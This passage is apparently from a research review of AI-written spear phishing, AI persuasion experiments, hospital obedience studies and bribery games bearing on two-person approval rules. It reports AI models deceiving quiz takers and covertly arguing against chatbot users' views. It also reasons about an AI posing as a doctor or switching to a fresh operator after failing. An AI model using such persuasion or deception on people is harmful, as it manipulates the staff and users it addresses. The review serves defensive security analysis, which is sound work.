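Each group had about 25 people, so chance could easily move a 54% result by 20 points in either direction, and the tie between AI and human experts is weak evidence that they were equally good. The comparison also favoured the AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, says that the experts' emails were only partly personalised and described a single project meant to appeal to people in many fields.

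*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, quotes an industry report that AI-enabled phishing gets click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. The experiment found the same two figures, so the industry report may not be separate evidence.

A much larger experiment gave lower click rates and a different ranking. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their program searched the web for each employee's email address and read the top five results. Language models then extracted the information about that person, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email.

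For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, using the same information and the same set of senders. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. Other employees got either a generic password scam written by a person or a generic survey invitation written by AI.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
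|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the personalised AI emails, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

The paper concludes that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. But everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, while most people who got a generic one did not, and the two groups may behave differently. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 600 recipients of the generic email who did have public information, about 6% of whom clicked. Personalisation therefore probably raised the click rate substantially but less than doubled it.

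More information about the target didn't make the AI's emails more effective. They fooled about 12% of the people with little or a moderate amount of public information, but only about 6% of those with the most, who were nearly as likely to click on a generic email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models were given more information, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details. People with a large public profile may also be more used to approaches from strangers.

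The expert did more than twice as well as the AI with the same information. Only 99 of the expert's emails arrived, so the true rate could be from about 16% to 33%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 10%. This is some of the clearest evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that cleverer attackers are better at influencing people. However, it only covers clicking a link, which is a much smaller step than sending $25 million.

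Current AI might close the gap, because Czybik and colleagues used small models that could run on a single graphics card, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in an informal trial. The university had also told employees to expect a phishing exercise, which probably made them more careful. Letting the emails past the spam filter may have made little difference, since the university's filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

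The AI's largest effect was on cost. Each of its emails cost about $0.03, or about $0.29 per click. If the expert's time was worth $60 an hour, the seven minutes spent on each email cost $7, or about $29 per click. The expert's emails drew clicks more often, but each click cost a hundred times as much. An attacker who wants one particular engineer would readily pay $29, while one who would accept any account at any of a thousand companies would use the AI.

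Personalised emails could also make attacks harder to spot from staff reports, because two employees who compare their emails may not realise they came from the same attacker. In this experiment the reused sender names would have revealed the connection, but an attacker could vary those too. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, recommends that organisations assume some accounts will eventually be compromised and concentrate on limiting the damage.

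### Ratings and stated intentions

Fake messages that use colleagues' names could cause trouble at work, so some researchers instead ask volunteers what they would do if they received one. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States. The AI model GPT-4o used each participant's description of their job to write them eight phishing emails.

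The emails had four levels of detail. The first mentioned only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague's name and a project they shared. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the first level to 43.0% at the fourth. On average, each extra level raised the odds of this answer by 28%. For example, odds of 1 to 2 would become 1.28 to 2, which raises the probability from 33% to 39%. But the change from one level to the next was uneven, and only the fourth level differed clearly from the first.

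These percentages don't predict how often people would really click, because the participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. A sensible person who knew that would never open the link, so many participants were presumably imagining what they would do if they didn't know. The comparison between the four levels is more useful, because the same people answered the same questions about each.

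Participants said they found an email convincing when its details matched their actual work and suspicious when they didn't. One email, for example, told a participant to bring lesson plans, which they never used. Some also noticed that a real request would have come by phone or chat. How a message arrived was a reason for doubt in 58 of the 62 comments that mentioned it. A real attacker would probably make more mistakes of this kind than GPT-4o did, because the participants had supplied accurate details themselves.

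Among people who said they wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth. If this also happens at work, personal detail helps the attacker both by getting more clicks and by delaying the first report.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected public posts from 200 Instagram profiles and had five AI models write almost 18,000 phishing emails based on them. They did not send any of the emails. Instead, one group of volunteers rated 35 of them, and another group rated 35 real phishing emails from an industry database. Each of the 70 volunteers saw three phishing emails and two genuine office emails.

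On a scale from 1 to 5, the average suspicion rating was 2.75 for the AI-written emails and 4.44 for the real phishing emails. People who saw the AI-written emails found them slightly less suspicious than the genuine office emails, which they rated 3.11.

The contrast with real phishing is less impressive than it looks, because the database consists of emails that somebody had reported and would be missing any that fooled every recipient. The volunteers were also judging emails written for other people. They could tell that an email sounded personal, but not whether the details were right, so they could not notice the kind of mistake that put off participants in Francia and colleagues' survey.

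## Experiments on persuading people to act against instructions

Someone who clicks a phishing link breaks at most a general rule about being careful. An operator who guards a barrier usually has a more specific instruction, such as never to reset a password without ringing the employee back, and an attacker needs the operator to break it. Convincing the operator that the rule is pointless may not be enough, because the operator may still follow it to keep the job. It may also be unnecessary, since an operator who thinks the rule is sensible may still break it once for a caller who sounds important and is in a hurry.

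### An overdose ordered by telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling studied the second kind of case in a real hospital. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 mg, twice the 10 mg daily maximum on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived, in about ten minutes.

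Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medicine on a telephone order, Astroten was not on the ward's list of approved drugs, and the nurses had no way of knowing who was calling. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the overdose and were stopped by a hidden observer. The pills were harmless. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if anyone refused. The study may therefore be weaker evidence about outrageous orders than about staff who have got used to breaking a rule, like the bank managers who gave both halves of a key to the maintenance engineer.

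At another hospital, Hofling's team described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses and asked what they would do, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of them were students and none had an impatient doctor on the phone, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, an organisation probably shouldn't put much trust in its operators' assurances that they would refuse an improper request.

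### Nurses who could ask a colleague

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with another order for an overdose. This time the caller gave the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar sedative Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two of them prepared to give the drug. Both studies were small, but a fall from 95% to 11% is much too large to be due to chance.

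JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the fall in compliance to the chance to discuss the decision with others. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. Familiarity with the drug could also explain the fall, because a nurse who has given Valium many times can recognise an overdose without asking anybody.

There are still good reasons to think consultation helped. A nurse who tells a colleague about an order will probably mention the dose, which half of Hofling's obedient nurses had overlooked. The colleague may know the drug or the doctor. The conversation also delays the nurse, which a caller in a desperate hurry is trying to prevent.

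A colleague's support can also make it easier to defy someone in authority. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that affected how many went that far.

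People can still follow a wrong order when colleagues are present. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues tested 48 hospital teams in a simulated emergency with an infant patient. Partway through, an actor playing a senior doctor came in and ordered a heart drug to be given at the wrong dose and in the wrong way. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it if they challenged it weakly or if the actor was more domineering.

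In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, respiratory therapy and paramedic students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. According to Simply Psychology, 21 of the 59 students never challenged the doctor directly. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes a simulation in which most medical and nursing students reported false vital signs after hearing actors playing colleagues report the same values.

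Unlike these teams, Rank and Jacobson's nurses could put the phone down and talk without the doctor listening, which may matter a good deal. A help-desk worker may benefit less from consulting a colleague while someone posing as an angry executive waits on the line.

Feeling responsible seems to matter too. A 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, which JoVE also cites, found that nurses who refused improper orders felt more personally responsible than those who obeyed. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form made it easier for a nurse to feel that the decision was the doctor's, and an impostor can easily make the same promise.

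### AI persuaders against human ones

Dr Smith had authority and barely argued, whereas most experiments on AI persuasion test chatbots that have no authority and must rely on argument.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) reports an early trial in which 820 people debated either another person or the AI model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people, which would raise an even chance to about 64%. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

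Later work suggests that personal information matters less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

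*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest comparison with human experts, with 18,978 conversations analysed. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They moved listeners 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them another 4.6 points. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

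The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37.

So the AI may have won by saying more rather than by finding arguments no human could have found. An organisation could remove much of that advantage by making outsiders submit requests on a short form, but its staff would still face a persuader as good as a coached debating champion. All these conversations were in writing, so it's also unclear what would happen on the telephone, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second.

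Other comparisons between AI and human persuaders have given mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results differed widely between studies, largely because the persuasion took place in different contexts.

### From opinions to acts

People who change their opinion may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a chat about something else, a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

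The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, but the second experiment didn't find a clear relationship either. In that experiment, presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would act was more effective at getting signatures, as was starting with small commitments and building up.

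The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If operators are similar, an attacker only has to get a help-desk worker to act on an existing wish to help callers, and doesn't need to convince the worker that identity checks are a bad idea. A guard whose whole job is to keep strangers out may be a harder target.

AI has also persuaded people to give up small amounts of money. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues on expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

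The experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these to an attack, because some of the persuaders were trying to harm the listener. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most of the quiz takers chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for successful persuasion. On each question the persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, and the quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

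People chose a wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so much of this was ordinary error. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans' deception by about 8. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the humans overall, though it was somewhat better at deceiving people.

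### Larger models

The 2025 study of 19 models offers some support for the premise that cleverer attackers are better at influencing people. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive.

Training a model to persuade can matter more than its size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change the listener's mind, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of the far larger GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

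Those models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026. The newer models in the 2026 contest with debaters moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in the earlier study. But that contest used the most effective known prompt and issues the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, so the increase can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

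### Fading effects and false claims

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 contest, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

This fading doesn't matter for many attacks. A help-desk worker who regrets a password reset the next morning has still let the attacker in. It would matter more to someone trying to recruit a lasting accomplice by argument alone, because they would have to keep renewing the effect.

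An AI can become less persuasive when it returns to the same person. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. After people confidently recognised one of Claude's arguments as deceptive, they followed 60% of its later advice, down from 73%. Liu and colleagues found no similar fall for human persuaders. An AI that fails to persuade one operator may therefore do better to try another than to try the same one again.

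More persuasive AI also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make up information led to more false claims without making it more persuasive.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. An operator would get little help from a feeling that something is off. The quiz takers did better when they could draw on their own knowledge, and followed Claude's advice almost twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

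### Starting the conversation

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the AI has to wait for a suitable moment to persuade someone. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation.

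Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, the eight weeks shifted 1 person in 100 and the single conversation shifted 21. The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade.

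This is reassuring about an AI assistant that a guard uses for recipes and holiday plans, because the assistant would have few natural chances to bring up the vault. It is less reassuring about help desks, because their staff have to listen to callers' requests, which makes them closer to the paid participants than to ordinary chatbot users.

### Staff with a duty to refuse

None of these AI experiments tested trained staff who had instructions to refuse. Most participants were members of the public. Those in the opinion studies lost nothing by being persuaded, signing the petition required a name and an email address, and the donation cost at most £1. Quiz takers lost money for wrong answers, but nobody risked a job or prosecution. By contrast, nurses interviewed in Iran for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* worried about legal threats and their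 professional standing if they made a mistake in carrying out an order.

Real stakes and a clear instruction should make operators more careful, and training might also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did an exercise playing a language model in training had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. That would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%, though the result was only just statistically significant.

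But Hofling's nurses also had training, rules and a patient to protect, and nearly all of them went to get the drug. An attacker could combine authority with argument by having an AI pose as a senior doctor and answer every objection immediately. The hospital studies used human callers who argued very little, and the AI studies used chatbots without authority, so neither measured how well the combination would work.

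A direct test would be difficult but possible. Hofling deceived nurses without their consent and left some of them distressed, which an ethics committee today would allow only under strict conditions. But employers already send staff fake phishing emails, and they could similarly arrange fake calls to a help desk in which the caller tries to get access to a harmless dummy account.

### Modest averages and single successes

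These results can be read as reassuring. The AI moved opinions by 10 or 15 points out of 100 in conversations that people had agreed to have, and most of that effect faded within months. Most of Rank and Jacobson's nurses refused a dangerous order. These findings roughly fit Hugo Mercier's argument that people are hard to persuade.

On the other reading, the average is the wrong measure, because an average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. An attacker would gain one operator in ten in the second case, but might never get a forbidden act in the first. In the 2026 contest, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, so at least some people switched sides.

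The Rank and Jacobson result is also less reassuring if an attacker needs only one nurse to obey. If 2 nurses in 18 would obey, an attacker who telephoned 20 similar nurses would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one to give an overdose. Because the study included so few nurses, the true rate could be as low as 1.4%, which would make the chance about 25%. Both figures assume that the nurses decide independently and that none warns the others.

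Small studies can't show which reading is right for a well-guarded barrier, because the success rates that matter may be very low. Suppose researchers called 300 trained operators and all of them refused. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who called another 300 operators would have a 95% chance of persuading at least one.

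## What a second approver adds in theory and in the laboratory

Organisations use the two-person rule to make each attempt less likely to work, because the attacker has to get two people to agree to the same improper request. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the two people fail independently.

### Two independent approvers

Suppose an approver wrongly agrees to an attacker's request with probability p = 0.05. If a second approver is equally fallible and the two fail independently, both agree with probability p² = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, so each attempt is twenty times less likely to work than with one approver.

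As with phishing emails, the benefit shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99% against one approver and 22% against two. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance against two rises to about 92%, so the second approver mostly gives the organisation more time to notice the attempts.

Adding a second approver also increases the number of proper requests that are refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 3% of them, the pair refuses almost 6%, and staff who find this annoying may look for ways around the rule.

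The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully in a pair as alone. An approver who expects a colleague to catch any mistake may hardly look. If this raises p from 5% to 22%, p² is about 5%, and the pair is no better than one careful person.

### Shared causes

A single event may also cause both approvers to fail, which is called a common-cause failure. Malicious software might show both the same false payment, or someone posing as their boss might tell both to hurry.

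Suppose a fifth of each approver's failures come from causes like these, which always fool both. Those causes contribute 0.2p = 0.01. The other four-fifths still occur independently, so they fool both approvers with probability (0.8p)² = 0.0016. The total is about

0.2p + (0.8p)² = 0.0116,

which is a fourfold improvement on a single approver instead of a twentyfold one. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 69%.

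Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so adding approvers barely helps. A third would lower the total only from 0.0116 to about 0.0101, and even an unlimited number could not bring it below 0.01. Reducing the shared part from a fifth to a twentieth would lower it to about 0.0048 with just two approvers. An organisation would gain more by giving its two approvers separate screens and separate ways of checking a request than by adding a third who looks at the same screen. Reliability engineers do a similar calculation for backup pumps and generators, which can all fail in one flood.

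Approvers can fail together even without a shared screen or boss, because some requests are more convincing than others. Suppose nine requests in ten fool nobody and the tenth fools each approver half the time. The average failure rate is still 5%, but both approvers fail 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of the time, only half as often as one person. In general, the chance that a request fools two equally fallible approvers is the square of the average failure rate plus its variance between requests. That variance could be large, judging by how widely click rates differed between emails in the San Diego phishing trial.

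### Any k of n

Under a strict two-person rule, one lost key locks everybody out. A more forgiving version is k-of-n approval, in which any k of n key holders can act together. In 1979 Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer and a co-inventor of RSA, published a way to divide a secret number among n people so that any k of them can reconstruct it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The five people receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 13, 16, 2 and 5.

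Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the secret. The first and fourth holders, for example, have 10 and 2. The value changes by −8 over the three steps between them. Modulo 17, −8 is the same as 9, so the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back one step from the first holder's value gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but for every possible secret from 0 to 16 there is exactly one slope that fits, and each slope was equally likely. The one-time pad has the same kind of perfect secrecy. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require k people instead of two, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which k points determine.

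As with the pad, the proof doesn't cover what people do with the numbers. The person who sets up the scheme knows the secret, and so does anyone who controls the computer on which the holders combine their shares. A holder can also hand in a false share. If the fourth holder gives 3 instead of 2, the result is 1 instead of 7, and the first holder can't tell from the arithmetic that it is wrong. Two holders can also recover the secret for an attacker who has deceived or bribed them.

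Choosing k and n means trading the risk of a wrong approval against the risk of a lockout. If each of five holders wrongly agrees with probability 0.05, the chance that at least two do so is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023.

That is about nine times the 0.25% for two of two, because an attacker can succeed with any of ten pairs. The table compares several rules, assuming that each holder also has a 5% chance of losing the key. The third column applies the earlier assumption that a fifth of failures come from a cause that fools everybody.

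| Holders who must agree | Wrong approval, independent failures | Wrong approval, a fifth shared | Too few keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |

Requiring any two of five approvers protects poorly against attackers but very well against lost keys. Requiring any three of five looks better than requiring two of two in every column, but the shared cause removes most of its advantage against attackers.

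The 2.3% figure also depends on the attacker being able to approach all five holders without raising an alarm. If the first holder to refuse warns the others, the attacker needs the first two to agree, and the chance falls back to 0.25%.

### Bribing two officials

If an attacker offers bribes, the two approvers know what they are doing and may influence each other, so their decisions are much less likely to be independent. Economists have tested for independence with games in which volunteers can bribe one another. Many of these games build on the one in *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999), which has one briber and one official.

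*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) added a second official in an experiment with 192 people in Munich. In each round the briber had 12 units of money, worth 5 euro cents each, and could send any part of it to an official. The experimenter tripled the amount sent. An official who rejected the bribe kept only the original sum, and the rest went to the public, which was either four other participants or a charity. An official who accepted kept the tripled sum and then chose whether to do the briber's favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and cost the public 24.

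An official who cared only about the money from that round would take the bribe and do nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes. Schikora counted a deal as corrupt only if the official both took the bribe and did the favour.

In one version, two officials decided together, and each received the full tripled bribe, so each had the same incentive as an official deciding alone. They first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If they didn't agree after that, the bribe was refused, so an honest official always had a veto.

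Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals, and pairs completed 47%. If each member of a pair had behaved like a single official and decided independently, pairs would have completed about 6%. In another version, pairs had to split the bribe and still completed 42%.

Much of the increase came from officials who gave up their veto. Pairs with the full bribe disagreed at first in 32% of the possible deals, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. If every disagreement had ended in refusal, the pairs' rate of corrupt deals would have been about 24%, almost the same as the rate for single officials.

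Even 24% is well above 6%, so the discussions can't be the whole explanation. About 40% of the first, private choices in these pairs were for the corrupt deal, compared with 25% of single officials' decisions. Partners may have influenced each other in earlier rounds, or people may have found it easier to be corrupt with a partner.

The chats give some idea of how the honest officials lost. More than half of the 132 statements were arguments for a strategy that would bring in more bribes, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When somebody mentioned the harm, the next argument was usually about money, and most of those discussions ended in a corrupt deal.

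Pairs also bargained harder, seemingly turning down small bribes partly to get larger ones. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units had a 15% chance of success with a single official and 9% with a pair. A bribe of 7 units had a 47% chance with a single official and 63% with a pair.

This result is striking, but the main comparison included only 16 pairs and 24 single officials. The result also partly reflects whether officials kept their promises to the briber. A vault owner would be fairly happy with a guard who takes the money and leaves the door shut. In this game, the second official helped make the pair a more reliable partner for the briber, which would matter less to a thief who needs the door open only once and can't offer ten rounds of bribes.

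### With and without a chat

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested independence more directly. The experiment, for a student seminar at the University of Passau, had 177 participants. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and both had to accept it for the deal to go through. Only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. The groups changed after each of the five rounds, so officials had little reason to build a relationship with a particular firm.

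Without a chat, individual officials accepted 50% of the bribes, and both officials accepted 25%, exactly the rate expected if they decided independently. With a chat, individuals accepted 52%, but both accepted 41%, compared with about 27% expected from independent decisions. Talking hardly changed how willing people were to accept a bribe on average, but it made partners much more likely to make the same choice. They both accepted or both refused in 79% of cases, up from 50% without a chat.

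The figures with a chat imply a correlation of about 0.56 between partners' choices, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If two approvers with p = 0.05 were as strongly correlated, both would wrongly agree about 2.9% of the time, so the second would cut the risk by less than half. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the correlation would be similar among people who rarely accept bribes.

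The experiment also tested participants' integrity with very low stakes. The payoffs were imaginary, participants received snacks, and the experimenter represented harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The statistical test treated the 178 bribe offers as independent observations, although the same people decided on several of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

Other experimental evidence roughly fits the idea that talking matters. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups. According to Horten, group members could talk to each other. The dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students.

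In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people had to agree before they could pay a bribe, and Horten reports that they couldn't communicate. The experiment found no effect when people played once, but the rule reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The single-round result is a little surprising, because two people who were each as willing as one person alone, and who decided independently, should have agreed to bribe less often than one person would have bribed. Either sharing the decision made each of them more willing, or the experiment was too small to detect the difference.

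The conversation may not have to be about the bribe. *Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption* (Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which talking made partners more dishonest together, and concludes that seemingly innocent everyday conversation can contribute. If so, two guards who have shared night shifts for a year wouldn't become independent just because they were banned from discussing a request.

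Krasteva (2025), in *What Do You Recommend?*, suggests that talk may spread corruption more easily than honesty because people who start out honest are more likely to adjust to their colleagues than people who start out dishonest. In Schikora's experiment, the corrupt side usually won disagreements when both officials received the full bribe, but won only 53% of them when they had to split it.

A second official can still deter a briber who doesn't know what the two will do. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two officials reduced corruption by adding uncertainty. But the benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. Criminals who advertise for insiders are looking for much the same information, so keeping the approvers' names secret probably helps.

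### Matching dice

In 2015 the psychologists Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi published a simpler test of joint dishonesty. In the main version of the game, as *Corrupt Collaboration* describes it, player A rolls a die in private and reports a number. Player B sees the report, then does the same with another die. If the reported numbers match, each player gets that many euros, and otherwise neither gets anything. Player B is rather like a second approver, whose confirmation releases the money.

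Honest players would report a match in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported one in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone, for the same payment, reported matches in 54.9%. Half of the B players claimed a match in all 20 rounds, apparently without caring how implausible this looked.

Partners also seemed to influence each other's reports. Five A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time, compared with only 5 of the other 15 B players.

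Weisel and Shalvi also tried paying player B a fixed €1 a round, whatever the dice showed. This simple change cut the share of matches from 81.5% to about 42%. That is still far above the honest rate, so many people will lie just to benefit a partner. An approver whose bonus depends on how many deals go through has less incentive to refuse one than an approver on fixed pay.

The results were similar in Britain, where doubling the payments made no clear difference. Participants lied much less in later experiments with the same game. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental conditions from 34 papers, with 10,923 participants. When both players had the same stake in the dice game, pairs reported a match in 52% of rounds on average, so the 81.5% in the original experiment looks unusually high.

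The influence of partners did appear again in this larger collection. When player A reported a six every time, 68% of B players always claimed a match, compared with 26% when player A did not. Lying also increased over the rounds. Most players could not choose their partners, so this is hard to explain by dishonest people seeking each other out.

Across all the games, groups went about 36% of the way from complete honesty to the most profitable lie. They lied less when the lie cost other people or a charity money. The estimated effect of unequal or fixed payments was about 10 percentage points less lying, but the margin of error was wide and the effect was not statistically significant overall. Paying an approver a fixed wage could therefore still be useful.

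Leib and colleagues included only groups, so their analysis can't show whether pairs lie more than individuals. The original dice game is more relevant to that question because it compared pairs with people playing alone, but it had only 20 pairs and 36 lone players.

### Sharing the blame

People may also find wrongdoing easier when somebody else shares the responsibility. Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, compared two games in which wrongdoing gave an official and a citizen 20 units each and took 40 from a third person. In one game, the citizen had to offer a bribe and the official had to accept it. In the other, the official could act alone. Participants playing the official were 9 percentage points more likely to choose the wrongdoing when the citizen had offered a bribe.

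Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility. That seems plausible, but an official might also accept because refusing would disappoint the person who made the offer. Either explanation would count against a two-person rule, because in the earlier model of bribery a willing partner could reduce the bribe needed to overcome a clerk's reluctance.

### From student games to guarded sites

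Most participants in these experiments were students playing for at most a few tens of dollars. A guard at a weapons store has probably passed a background check, knows that the material could kill people, and might go to prison for taking a bribe. We can't predict from these games how often two such guards would take one together.

Several of the differences suggest that real guards would do better. None of the games in the analysis by Leib and colleagues involved detection or punishment. When Abbink and colleagues added a 0.3% chance in each round that a corrupt pair would lose all its earnings, corruption fell significantly. Groups also lied less in field studies, where they went 13% of the way to the most profitable lie, compared with 47% in laboratories. That gap may partly reflect who signs up for laboratory experiments.

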